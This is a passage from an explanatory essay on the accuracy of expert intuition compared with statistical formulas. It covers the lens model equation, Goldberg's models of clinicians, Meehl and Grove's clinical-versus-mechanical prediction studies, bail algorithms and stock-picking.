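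Paying closer attention to how an intuition feels does not solve this problem. Kahneman and Klein say that correct intuitions have no "subjective marker" to distinguish them from intuitions that come from a crude mental shortcut. In both cases a single answer comes to mind, and people usually do not know where it came from. Kahneman and Klein claim only that the correlation between confidence and accuracy is not consistently high.

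Baseball scouts also failed to learn despite having plenty of opportunity. Kahneman and Klein draw on the writer Michael Lewis, who described how scouts and managers often overlooked important variables and gave too much weight to things like a player's appearance. It is hard to blame only the environment in cases like this.

### Could people allow for what they never see?

Someone might object that the interviewer in the example is also at fault, because she knows that she rejected 900 people and never found out how they would have done. A good statistician with the same records would notice that most of the data were missing, so why can't she?

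Hogarth and colleagues say that people usually assume that what they have experienced matches what they will face, possibly because the assumption takes little mental effort and a rough idea of which way to go is often enough. To adjust for a mismatch, people would have to think about how they came by their information, which they may not be able to do. Hogarth and colleagues cite research on mutual fund advertisements as a case where they might be able to. But even people who know that something is missing may not know how to correct for it.

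Suppose the interviewer finds out that mentoring rescued 20 of her 100 hires. She can then work out that 60 were capable without help, but she can't tell from her records how many of the 900 applicants she rejected were capable. The number could be anything from 0, which would mean she found every capable applicant, to 900, in which case she would have done better to choose from the people she turned down.

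This is a good reason not to expect her to calculate her own skill, but it does not justify her confidence, because she could still realise that she doesn't know how skilled she is.

Research on the hot-stove effect further supports the view that bad reasoning is not always to blame. Denrell's paper shows that most Bayesian learners, who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, still underestimate the value of an option. In the bean experiment, Fazio and colleagues randomly assigned students to the two kinds of feedback, so a difference in ability is unlikely to explain why only one group misjudged the good beans more often than the bad ones.

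Knowing about the problem may not be enough either. *Behavioral Decision Theory* describes a waiter in a busy restaurant who thinks he can tell which customers will tip generously, and gives them better service. They do tip well, but perhaps only because of the service. To find out, he would have to serve some of them badly and give good service to some customers he expects to tip poorly. If his judgment is accurate, the experiment will cost him money. Einhorn and Hogarth doubt that everyone in this position would choose to learn. To test her own judgment, the interviewer would have to hire some of the applicants she expects to fail, and her employer would have to pay for any who did.

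## How is a judge's skill separated from the predictability of the task?

A researcher may know the outcome of every case, unlike the interviewer in the hiring example, but still can't measure a judge's skill from accuracy alone. A weather forecaster may be right more often than a personnel manager because rain is easier to predict than job performance. To compare the two fairly, the researcher has to work out how accurate anyone could have been with the cues each judge had.

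Since the 1960s, many psychologists have used the lens model, which Egon Brunswik set out in 1952, to separate a judge's skill from the predictability of the task. In the model, the judge sees only cues, which stand between the judge and the outcome like a lens. Each cue is imperfectly related to the outcome.

### Two regressions and one equation

*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) illustrates the model with a study by Einhorn. Physicians examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a form of cancer, and estimated how long each patient would survive. The cues were features of the slides, and the outcome was how many months each patient actually lived.

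The researcher runs two regressions on the same cues. A regression finds the weights that bring a weighted sum of the cues as close as possible to something else. Here the first regression predicts the outcome, *Y*ₑ (e for environment), and the second predicts the judgment, *Y*ₛ (s for subject):

$$Y_e = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_{e,j} X_j + \varepsilon_e \qquad\qquad Y_s = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_{s,j} X_j + \varepsilon_s$$

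Each *X* is a cue, each β is the weight on that cue, and each ε is the part the weighted sum does not predict. The first set of weights describes how the features of a slide relate to survival, and the second describes how the physician used those features.

In 1964 the psychologist Ledyard Tucker gave the lens model equation the form that researchers still use:

$$r = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

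| Term | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | Accuracy | The correlation between the judgments and the outcomes |
| *R*ₑ | Predictability of the task | How closely the best weighted sum of the cues follows the outcome |
| *R*ₛ | Consistency of the judge | How closely a weighted sum of the cues follows the judge's own judgments |
| *G* | Match of cue weights | The correlation between the predictions of the two regressions, which is 1 if the judge weights the cues in the right proportions |
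| *C* | Unmodelled knowledge | The correlation between the parts of the outcome and the judgment that the regressions leave unexplained |

The equation has two terms because a judge can be accurate in two ways. Each regression splits its target into a predicted part and a leftover part that does not correlate with any of the cues. So the judgments can correlate with the outcomes only if the two predicted parts correlate, which the first term measures, or the two leftover parts do, which the second term measures. *R*ₑ and *R*ₛ give the sizes of the predicted parts, and the square roots give the sizes of the leftover parts.

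Suppose a judge has *G* = 0.9 and *R*ₛ = 0.8, with no unmodelled knowledge (*C* = 0), and works on two tasks. In the first, the cues predict the outcome well (*R*ₑ = 0.8), so accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.58. In the second, they predict it poorly (*R*ₑ = 0.3), so accuracy is only 0.22.

| | Predictable task (*R*ₑ = 0.8) | Noisy task (*R*ₑ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| A perfectly consistent model of the judge | 0.72 | 0.27 |
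| The best weights, applied consistently | 0.80 | 0.30 |

This person is equally skilled at both tasks, though the accuracies in the top row alone might suggest an expert at one and a failure at the other. The bottom row gives the highest accuracy anyone could achieve with a weighted sum of these cues. Larrick and Feiler give the extreme case of a fair coin, where *R*ₑ is 0 and there is nothing to master.

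The middle row shows how much accuracy a judge loses through inconsistency. Kahneman and Klein call inconsistency a major weakness of informal judgment, because people who see the same information on two occasions often reach different conclusions. A formula with the judge's own weights always gives the same answer to the same case, so its *R*ₛ is 1, the second term of the equation disappears, and its accuracy is *G* × *R*ₑ. In this example, replacing the judge with the formula raises accuracy by a quarter in both tasks, even though the formula contains no knowledge that the judge lacked.

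### Goldberg's models of 29 clinicians

Whether this works with real judges depends on what they know that a weighted sum leaves out. The model is more accurate than the judge when

$$G\,R_e\,(1-R_s) > C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The left side is what the judge loses through inconsistency, and the right side is what the judge gains from knowledge the model leaves out. Goldberg's *Man versus Model of Man* (1970) compared the two using personality test profiles that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from 861 psychiatric patients at seven hospitals and clinics. Each patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, and 29 clinical psychologists had rated each profile from least to most psychotic.

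Each profile consisted of 11 scores. For each psychologist, Goldberg ran a regression that predicted that psychologist's ratings from the scores, without using the patients' diagnoses. He then checked whether the psychologist or the model agreed better with the diagnoses. The task seemed hard for the models because clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on the pattern the scores made together, which a weighted sum cannot capture.

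When Goldberg built the models from all 861 cases, 25 of the 29 were more accurate than the psychologists they were based on. He also built models from some of the cases and compared them with the psychologists on the rest. Of the models built from half of the cases, 86% were still more accurate, as were 72% of those built from only a tenth. No psychologist was much more accurate than his or her model.

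The advantage was regular but small. The average clinician's accuracy was 0.28, and the average model's was 0.31. The components of the equation explain why:

- The task was fairly unpredictable, with *R*ₑ = 0.46, so even the best weights would have given an accuracy of only 0.46.
- The average clinician had *G* = 0.68 and *R*ₛ = 0.77, which makes the first term about 0.24.
- *C* was 0.08, which adds nearly 0.05 through the second term.

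A model of a clinician removes the clinician's inconsistency but also loses the unmodelled knowledge, so the net gain was only 0.03. Kahneman and Klein call Goldberg's result, that a crude model of a person can beat that person, the most dramatic illustration of how inconsistency affects accuracy. But these clinicians lost much more accuracy by giving the scores the wrong weights, which accounts for the remaining gap from 0.31 to 0.46.

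The results also differed between hospitals. In five of the seven samples, the average model was more accurate than the average clinician. In one sample of 181 patients, the clinicians were clearly more accurate than the models (0.20 against 0.13). *C* was 0.19 in that sample, and about half of the clinicians' accuracy came from the second term, so they seem to have noticed something that their models did not include.

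*R*ₛ falls below 1 when a judge is inconsistent, but also when a judge consistently follows a rule that a weighted sum can't express. Goldberg's group results suggest that much of the problem was random error. He averaged all 29 ratings of each patient, which should cancel out errors that differ from one psychologist to the next. The average rating had an *R*ₛ of 0.89. Its accuracy was 0.35, higher than the typical model's, and modelling the average did not improve accuracy further.

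Goldberg proposed the method for situations in which nobody knows the outcomes. His example was a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who only occasionally hears what happened to callers. A researcher could model this psychologist from the calls and the ratings alone, but could not tell whether the psychologist was worth modelling. Among the 29 clinicians, consistency was unrelated to accuracy. Agreement with the group was also an unreliable guide. Models of clinicians who closely agreed with the group did about as well as the group's average rating, while models of those who agreed less did either much better or much worse.

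### What five decades of studies found

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined lens model results from 259 tasks in 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments. The tasks ranged from laboratory exercises with two cues to the work of practising professionals. This was a working paper. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks from 86 papers and comes to the same main conclusions. The averages in the working paper were:

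| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Accuracy (*r*) | 0.55 |
| Match of cue weights (*G*) | 0.81 |
| Predictability (*R*ₑ) | 0.79 |
| Consistency (*R*ₛ) | 0.80 |
| Unmodelled knowledge (*C*) | 0.05 |
| Accuracy of a model of the judge (*G* × *R*ₑ) | 0.64 |

People did fairly well on average, but their accuracy on individual tasks ranged from slightly below zero to a perfect 1. The models scored 0.64 against people's 0.55, a larger advantage than in Goldberg's study. However, this advantage was calculated from the components, and Karelaia and Hogarth caution that the real test of a model is how well it does on new cases.

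They also tested whether people judge less skilfully when the task is noisy. They measured skill by *G* × *R*ₛ, which leaves out the task's predictability, *R*ₑ. Across all the tasks, neither *G* nor *R*ₛ had any noticeable correlation with *R*ₑ, so low accuracy in a noisy task is poor evidence that the judge is unskilled. In studies outside the laboratory, however, judges were more consistent when the task was more predictable (a correlation of 0.52).

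Experts had an average accuracy of 0.49 and novices 0.56, a difference that was not statistically significant. After adjusting for predictability and unmodelled knowledge, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts applied their weights more consistently than novices but did not choose better weights.

This adjustment may be unfair to the experts, because some of their expertise would take the form of unmodelled knowledge. Their average *C* was 0.17, compared with 0.03 for novices. Replacing novices with models of themselves would have raised accuracy by 0.11, but doing the same to experts would have raised it by only 0.01. On average, the models were more accurate than the people they imitated, and Kahneman and Klein cite the meta-analysis as strong support for the general superiority of such models, but there was almost no gain in the 27 tasks with experts. The comparison between experts and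 novices is rough, because they mostly did different tasks.

### Learning from several uncertain cues

These averages describe how well people judge, but not how they learned to. Psychologists have studied that learning in experiments on multiple-cue probability learning. According to the annotated bibliography *Cue Probability Learning* (2022), in 1955 Smedslund ran the first such study after Brunswik's own work. Kenneth Hammond in the United States, and Mats Björkman and his student Berndt Brehmer in Sweden, later began large research programmes.

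In a multiple-cue probability learning experiment, a participant sees several cues and predicts a number or a category, over many trials. The encyclopedia entry *Multiple-Cue Probability Learning* explains that the cues can be as simple as colours. Each cue predicts the outcome only some of the time. In most of these experiments, the participant learns the right answer after each prediction, which makes the environment close to a kind one.

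In the learning studies that Karelaia and Hogarth analysed, people's accuracy rose from 0.41 in the first block of trials to 0.59 in the last, after about 100 trials on average. Outcome feedback may not have caused this improvement, because *G* × *R*ₛ rose by 0.17 when people received it and by 0.28 when they received no feedback. Karelaia and Hogarth attribute this difference to starting levels and other features of the tasks. After adjusting for these, they found no evidence that outcome feedback helped, but they did find that information about how the cues related to the outcome helped. They cannot rule out a modest benefit from outcome feedback, because only ten of the tasks had no feedback.

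Brehmer was more pessimistic. Karelaia and Hogarth cite his 1980 article "In one word: Not from experience" for the view that outcome feedback does not help people learn complex, uncertain tasks. It can help in simple tasks, such as those with two cues. In 1973 Hammond and two colleagues reported that outcome feedback could hold learning back.

A calculation shows why noisy outcomes are such poor teachers. Suppose a learner has found exactly the right weights. Compared with someone who guesses the average every time, the learner's typical error is smaller by the proportion

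$$1 - \sqrt{1 - R_e^2}$$

With *R*ₑ = 0.8, the reduction in error is 40%, which a learner would probably notice. With *R*ₑ = 0.3, it is less than 5%, so the learner would still be wrong by almost as much as before. After a few bad misses, the learner could easily abandon the right weights, because a wrong rule that happened to work several times in a row would look better.

Brehmer and Kuylenstierna (1978), in *Task information and performance in probabilistic inference tasks*, ran four experiments with a single cue. Telling participants that the task was probabilistic, so no rule would work every time, did not get them to adopt the kind of strategy it called for. Brehmer and Kuylenstierna (1980), in *Content and consistency in probabilistic inference tasks*, used several cues and a subject matter that participants themselves regarded as uncertain. This did not change their general approach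 either.

People may learn better outside the laboratory than in it, partly because cues in ordinary life often overlap. A sick patient may have a fever, look pale and be unusually quiet, so a doctor who misses one sign can still use another. Karelaia and Hogarth compared studies in which people had a chance to learn the task with studies in which they did not. When the cues overlapped heavily, *G* × *R*ₛ was 0.83 with the chance to learn and 0.46 without it. When the cues were unrelated, the chance to learn made no difference. Yet only 8% of the laboratory learning studies had heavily overlapping cues. These comparisons are between different studies, and each group with heavily overlapping cues had only about a dozen tasks, but they suggest that experimenters often chose conditions in which people learn badly.

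How experimenters present the cues also matters. *An investigation of the role of some person and situation variables* compared cues shown as numbers with cues shown as graphics. Greater working memory capacity, the ability to hold more in mind at once, helped people more when the cues were graphic. Most earlier experiments had used numbers, and the paper concludes that researchers need to re-evaluate what they inferred from those experiments.

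People may also learn a simpler rule than the one the task follows. *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* reports three experiments in which additional feedback could help if it let participants work out which direction each cue pointed in. They then seemed to add up the cues, even though the real relationship was not a simple sum. Adding up the cues is often accurate enough. Goldberg describes an earlier experiment in which people learned a complicated rule about the size, shape and colour of objects. One participant reached an accuracy of 0.84, and a weighted sum based on that participant's judgments reached 0.89, although the experimenters had deliberately chosen a rule that was not a weighted sum.

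### Low predictability or a missing cue?

The lens model equation requires a measurable outcome, and errors in measuring it make judges look worse. Suppose a hospital's records of outcomes correlate only 0.8 with what really happened. If the errors are random, a task with a true *R*ₑ of 0.8 will appear to have an *R*ₑ of 0.64. When Kaufmann and colleagues corrected 31 lens model studies for such problems, both the estimated components and the advantage of models over judges rose. In Goldberg's study the "outcome" was itself a diagnosis, so a psychologist who disagreed with it may sometimes have been right.

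The equation also measures accuracy only as a correlation, so a physician who overestimates every patient's survival by exactly a year would get the same *r* without that error. Karelaia and Hogarth add that the method in effect treats errors in both directions as equally bad, which may not suit practical decisions. For a neonatal nurse, missing an infection is usually much worse than raising a false alarm.

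The researcher's choice of cues is harder to check. *R*ₑ measures how well the listed cues predict the outcome when added together, but experts may be using cues that aren't on the list. The neonatal nurses relied on some signs of infection that were not yet in the medical literature. A researcher who had listed only the textbook signs could have found a low *R*ₑ and concluded that early infection was nearly unpredictable.

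This mistake can show up when the judge knows something the model leaves out. Suppose the judge from the worked example, in the noisy task with *R*ₑ = 0.3, uses a valid cue that the researcher omitted, so that *C* is 0.5. The second term then adds 0.29, which raises the judge's accuracy from 0.22 to 0.50. This is well above the supposed maximum of 0.30, and replacing the judge with a model would cut accuracy to 0.27.

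Karelaia and Hogarth found signs of this in real studies. *C* averaged 0.03 in tasks where the researcher gave people the value of every cue, and 0.13 in tasks where people had to find or assess the cues for themselves. The difference suggests that people were using information missing from the researchers' lists. Among tasks with more than three cues, people were also more accurate when they assessed the cues for themselves (0.62 against 0.46).

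A *C* near zero is harder to interpret. It suggests the judge has no useful knowledge beyond the weighted sum, but the outcome might still depend on a cue that neither the judge nor the researcher has noticed. Before anyone identified the early signs of infection in newborns, a study of inexperienced nurses could have found both a low *R*ₑ and a *C* of zero.

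## Why do simple formulas match or beat experienced professionals?

A model of a judge can only apply weights that the judge already uses. Psychologists have also compared professionals with formulas that aren't derived from the professionals' judgments. Some of these formulas are fitted to past outcomes, while others simply count the facts in a person's favour. Psychologists call it clinical prediction when a person weighs the information in their head, and mechanical prediction when a fixed rule combines it. The distinction concerns only how the information is combined, so a formula can include a psychiatrist's impression of a patient, and a psychiatrist can interpret a test score intuitively.

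### Meehl's twenty studies

Meehl's 1954 book reviewed about 20 comparisons between formulas and professional judgment. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes how some of the early comparisons worked.

The oldest comparison dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 offenders on parole from three Illinois prisons. He listed 21 facts, such as the type of crime and the number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable in each case according to expert opinion. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for every offender.

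In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from an aptitude test and the student's high school record. The counsellors had the same information, plus more tests, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, but for men the equation accounted for 8 percentage points more of the variation in grades.

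Wittman's 1941 study compared psychiatrists with a scale in predicting how well patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock treatment. The scale combined 30 ratings, using weights that somebody had chosen by judgment. Across all 343 patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatrists about 45%. Many of the ratings were themselves impressions, including whether a patient had an "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic" character.

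Most of the unfairness in these contests helped the professionals. Sarbin's counsellors had more information than the equation. In Wittman's study, staff decided at a meeting how well each patient had done, and Grove and Meehl suspect this inflated the psychiatrists' score. They say the formula did at least as well as the clinicians in every study Meehl reviewed, including one he originally counted as a win for the clinicians but should have scored as a tie.

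### How often do formulas win?

Grove and four colleagues later analysed 136 studies of health and human behaviour, and published the full results in 2000. They included a study only if the professionals had at least as much information as the formula, and in most studies they had more. One side had to win by a reasonable margin, such as 60% correct against 50%, or a correlation of 0.57 against 0.50. By the published count, which Kahneman and Klein report, formulas were ahead in 63 studies and professionals in 8, with no clear difference in 65. (Grove and Meehl's earlier summary gives 64, 8 and 64.)

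Formulas had a clear lead in fewer than half of the studies. Grove and Meehl count the ties in favour of formulas because formulas usually cost less. Meehl once estimated that discussing a patient at a case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. Lower cost is a good reason to use an equally accurate formula, but it does not make the formula more accurate.

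The eight studies that favoured clinicians had no obvious features in common. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas where clinicians were reliably better, but concluded that chance and the clinicians' extra information probably explained these eight results. If the two methods were equally good, we would expect each to win about half of the 71 studies in which one did better than the other.

The size of the advantage also depends on what people are predicting. In 2013 Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, combined 25 samples of employees and students. These were the average correlations with later performance:

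| Outcome | Formula | Professional judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Job advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic measures | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formulas' correlation with job performance is more than 50% higher than that of professional judgment, but the gain in correct choices is smaller. If scores and performance follow a normal distribution, someone choosing the better of two random applicants would be right about 65% of the time with the formula and 59% with professional judgment. An employer who hires hundreds of people would benefit, but would still make many mistakes.

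The small studies behind the last row differ widely in their results. In one sample of 38 students, faculty ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with the outcome, compared with 0.54 for the formula. A formula usually fits the cases used to build it better than it fits new ones. When Kuncel and colleagues corrected for this more strictly, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes but did not reverse.

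Medical diagnosis is a more serious exception. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that rules for diagnosing disease were rarely better than clinical judgment. The method that ruled out disease in more patients generally also missed more of those who had it. The review suggests that many of the differences came from where each method drew the line between sick and well. A doctor who sends every doubtful case for tests will miss fewer diseases than a rule that recommends fewer tests, even if both rank the patients by risk in the same order.

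### A formula with equal weights

The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in the 1970s that a formula often works well even if nobody has calculated the best weights. Someone chooses cues that are each known to predict a higher or lower outcome, puts them on a common scale and adds them up. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores are spread, puts the cues on a common scale.

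Suppose an employer has three applicants and three cues: test scores, grades and interview ratings. Test scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, grades average 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and interview ratings average 5 with a standard deviation of 2.

| Applicant | Test | Grade | Interview | Standardised scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 75 | 2.8 | 5 | +1.5, −0.5, 0 | +1.0 |
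| Ben | 65 | 3.4 | 6 | +0.5, +1.0, +0.5 | +2.0 |
| Carla | 55 | 3.0 | 9 | −0.5, 0, +2.0 | +1.5 |

The formula ranks Ben first, as he is above average on all three cues. An interviewer who had just met Carla might well prefer her. If the employer added up the raw scores instead, Ana would win easily, because test scores vary by many more points than the other two cues. This may help explain why Grove and Meehl found that adding up raw scores worked less well than weighting them.

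It seems wasteful to give a good cue the same weight as a poor one, but the loss is often small. Suppose the best weights for these cues are in the ratio 3:2:1, and the cues correlate 0.3 with one another. The correlation between the best weighted sum and the equally weighted sum is then

$$\frac{9.6}{\sqrt{20.6 \times 4.8}} \approx 0.97$$

where 9.6 is the covariance of the two sums, and 20.6 and 4.8 are their variances. If the best weights have an accuracy of 0.50, equal weights have an accuracy of 0.50 × 0.97, or about 0.48. A person who used the best weights with a consistency of 0.8, and had no other useful knowledge, would manage only 0.40. In this example, applying the weights inconsistently costs five times as much accuracy as choosing the wrong ones.

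Getting the direction of a cue wrong is much worse. If the employer subtracted the interview rating instead of adding it, accuracy would fall to about 0.33. Equal weights therefore work only if somebody knows which facts matter and whether each is a good or bad sign.

Dawes also studied graduate school admissions. In the results Kuncel and colleagues list for his 1971 study, a formula based on ability, past achievement and the quality of the student's college correlated 0.40 with later success. The admissions committee's average rating correlated 0.19, although that figure came from only 23 students and the formula's from 111. This formula used regression weights rather than equal ones, but it had only a few cues, and the committee could see all of them.

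### Why weak cues favour formulas

Kahneman and Klein argue that people usually find simple, strong cues if they get enough experience and quick feedback, and that none of the studies showed clinicians missing a highly valid cue that the formula used. They therefore don't think these results show that people are bad at learning. People have more trouble with weak cues. A statistical analysis is more likely to detect them, and a formula then uses them in the same way every time.

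A rough calculation shows how hard it is to notice a weak cue. For a correlation *r* to be about twice its standard error, a careful observer needs around

$$n \approx \left(\frac{2}{r}\right)^2$$

cases. That is 16 cases for a correlation of 0.5, but 400 for a correlation of 0.1. Someone relying on memory would have to keep all 400 in mind, including the dull ones, while other cues were changing at the same time.

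Kahneman and Klein give bank loans as an example. Few borrowers default, so a loan officer sees few of the cases that matter most. If 3% default, an officer who approves 500 loans will see only about 15 defaults, and may remember two or three vividly. They say that formulas have largely replaced loan officers' judgment, and that decisions have become faster, cheaper and less open to improper influence by race or gender.

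They also expect formulas to do better at the opposite extreme, when a task is almost perfectly predictable, because people can know exactly what to do and still make occasional mistakes when their attention lapses. Their example is automatic trains at airports. People have the best chance of matching formulas between these extremes, where the cues are strong enough to learn but the task is not so routine that only attention matters.

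The lens model studies only partly support this explanation. They give good evidence that inconsistency makes people's judgements less accurate, but Karelaia and Hogarth did not find that people judged less skilfully in noisy tasks overall. So it is less clear that formulas have a bigger advantage when validity is low.

### Do professionals improve with experience?

Grove and Meehl found that experience made little or no difference to how clinicians compared with formulas. Years of professional education made no real difference either. Larrick and Feiler cite early studies in which practising clinical psychologists were no better than psychology students at diagnosis.

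Comparing experienced and inexperienced people can be misleading because they may differ in other ways. Simon Goldberg and colleagues (2016) partly avoided this problem by following the same 170 psychotherapists for almost five years on average. (He is not the Goldberg who modelled the 29 clinicians.) The data included 6,591 patients who filled in a questionnaire about their symptoms and daily functioning. As therapists gained experience, their patients' average improvement became very slightly smaller, although some therapists did get better and fewer patients left therapy early.

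These results do not prove that practice is useless. Nobody assigned patients to therapists at random, so experienced therapists may have received harder cases, although the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for several patient and caseload characteristics. The fall in early departures may also have lowered experienced therapists' averages, if they persuaded struggling patients to stay and those patients made only modest progress. And helping someone recover takes more than accurate judgment, so a therapist's predictions may improve even if their patients' outcomes do not.

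Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005) reviewed 62 studies that related physicians' years in practice, or age, to their medical knowledge or quality of care. In 32 studies, doctors with more years in practice performed worse on every measure. In another 13 they did worse on some measures, and in 13 there was no association. They did better on every measure in only one study.

Most of this evidence compares different doctors at one time, so it cannot easily separate the effect of ageing from that of having trained in an earlier decade. A doctor who qualified in 1970 may be less familiar with a recent guideline without having lost any skill at recognising a sick patient. Tests of knowledge and checks on whether doctors follow guidelines detect that unfamiliarity but largely miss the skill. The review is a good reason not to treat long service as proof of quality, but it is much weaker evidence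 about intuition at the bedside.

### When the professional decides which outcomes anyone sees

Burgess's parole study had the same gap as the interviewer's hiring records, because it included only prisoners whom the board had released. The Pennsylvania parole board's records also have this gap. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes that state's system, in which the board considers offenders with longer sentences once they have served half of the maximum term.

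Missing outcomes also make it hard to test a formula. If a formula recommends releasing someone whom a judge jailed, researchers can't check whether it was right, because they can't observe what that person would have done if released. The judge may also have seen something in court that was missing from the records.

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, tried to solve this problem for bail. They trained an algorithm on records of about 750,000 defendants in New York City to predict who would fail to appear in court. The algorithm was much more complicated than Dawes's formulas, but the question was the same. Their method relied on some judges releasing more people than others, even though cases reach them more or less at random.

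In an invented example, two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to appear, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 do. The researchers have the algorithm choose the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. If 8 of those 10 failed to appear, only 10 of the remaining 80 did. The algorithm has then matched the strict judge's release rate with four fewer failures to appear. The researchers know the outcome for everyone it chose between, because the lenient judge released all 90.

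This comparison only measures the effect of making a lenient judge stricter. To estimate the effect of letting the algorithm make every decision, Kleinberg and colleagues also had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, based on similar defendants whom judges did release. They concluded that the algorithm could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures to appear.

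One objection is that the defendants being compared were similar only on paper. If judges jailed people partly because of worrying signs in the courtroom, those people may have been riskier than their records suggested, and the estimated benefits would be too large. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this and found that the jailed defendants would have to be much riskier than their records suggested to cancel out the gains. Judges may also care about things other than the predicted outcome, such as violence or whether a defendant has children at home, and a judge who knowingly accepts a higher risk for such a reason has not necessarily predicted badly.

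The economist Ashesh Rambachan (2024) made weaker assumptions about what judges want and what they privately know. He estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges made systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' behaviour. This supports the claim that some judges predict badly, which is weaker than the claim that an algorithm should replace them all. Both studies rely on past records, and in a real court judges could usually ignore the algorithm's advice.

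### Broken legs

Meehl himself described a case in which a person should overrule a formula. A sociologist's equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. If the sociologist then learns that the professor has just broken his leg and is in a hip cast, the sociologist should discard that estimate.

A formula may omit rare facts like this because each occurs too seldom to be worth including. But there are many kinds, so together they could affect a substantial number of people. Clinicians often say this is why they need to use their judgment.

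Grove and Meehl reply that if clinicians were usually right when they overruled a formula, they would be more accurate than the formula overall, and the studies show that they are not. But Grove and Meehl acknowledge that this doesn't show clinicians are wrong about broken legs in particular. Clinicians also disagree with formulas because they weight ordinary facts badly or inconsistently, and the resulting errors could hide a smaller number of excellent corrections.

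Suppose a clinician and a formula make yes-or-no predictions about 1,000 people and disagree about 200:

| Reason for disagreeing | Cases | Clinician right | Formula right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare, decisive fact | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Different or inconsistent weights | 180 | 70 | 110 |
| Total | 200 | 88 | 112 |

The clinician is less accurate than the formula overall, even though she is right about 90% of the decisive facts. If she followed the formula except in those 20 cases, she would be right in 128 of the 200, more than with either method alone. If she ignored decisive facts but kept weighting everything else in her own way, she would be right in only 72.

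Grove and Meehl suggest that clinicians might learn to overrule a formula occasionally, with a high threshold for doing so, but in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this. It is hard to recognise a real broken-leg exception. A hip cast is easy to see, and people agree about what it prevents. When a parole board overrules a formula because a prisoner seems to have changed, both the change and its consequences are much less certain.

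### What a formula needs from people

The professionals in these studies often contributed to the formula that beat them. Burgess relied on expert opinion to decide which facts were favourable, and Wittman's scale used psychiatrists' ratings. The notebook page *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004) describes the same approach to reading heart traces, in which researchers ask doctors which features they look at and fit a statistical model to those features. Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people are good at collecting information but less good at combining it.

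Professionals may also notice when the world has changed. Kuncel and colleagues doubt that this gives them much of an advantage in hiring. They point out that the main components of managers' work have stayed much the same for decades, and that a formula usually still works when the cues change in importance, unless a good sign becomes a bad one. They had found no example of that. However, their argument is about ranking people. After a recession, a formula could still rank loan applicants correctly but badly overestimate how many will repay, and somebody would have to notice and correct it.

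Kahneman and Klein agree with other researchers in Klein's tradition that a usable formula has demanding requirements:

1. People must be confident that they have listed the right variables.
2. There must be a reliable, measurable outcome.
3. There must be a body of similar cases.
4. The benefits must justify the cost of building it.
5. Conditions must be unlikely to change so much that it becomes obsolete.

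Bank loans meet these requirements well, but building fires do not, because they differ so much and their outcomes are hard to compare. Early infection in newborns failed the first requirement until researchers interviewed the nurses.

Comparing a person with a formula also requires a measurable outcome, recorded cues and many similar cases, so the 136 studies come from tasks that were already fairly suitable for formulas. Their results are strong evidence about predicting grades, job performance or parole violations, but much weaker evidence about fire commanders, because nobody has built a formula to compare them with.

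Even a good formula needs people to monitor it. Kahneman and Klein warn that this is difficult because operators tend to become passive and less vigilant once an algorithm is in charge, a problem known as automation bias. Staff who have relied on a formula for years may therefore not notice when it stops working.

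## Do professional stock-pickers have skill?

Fund managers get better feedback than the interviewer or the parole board. Prices show within seconds how shares are doing, including those a manager decided not to buy. If stock-pickers still fail to develop skill, we should suspect that the cues predict very little, since missing outcomes are an unlikely explanation. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who listed stockbrokers among the professions whose experienced members perform poorly.

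### How competition uses up a cue

Suppose a company's shares cost $100, and a public report of strong orders means they will probably be worth $110 next month. Anyone who understands the report can profit by buying at $100, and this buying pushes the price up until it is close to $110. After that, an analyst who relies on the report can be right that the company will do well but has no reason to expect its shares to beat the market.

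In the stock market, the validity of a cue depends on how many other people use it. A sign that a share is cheap stops working once enough traders know it, whereas an infection in a newborn does not become harder to spot when more nurses learn the signs. A manager's experience can also go out of date, because a pattern learned ten years ago may since have become common knowledge.

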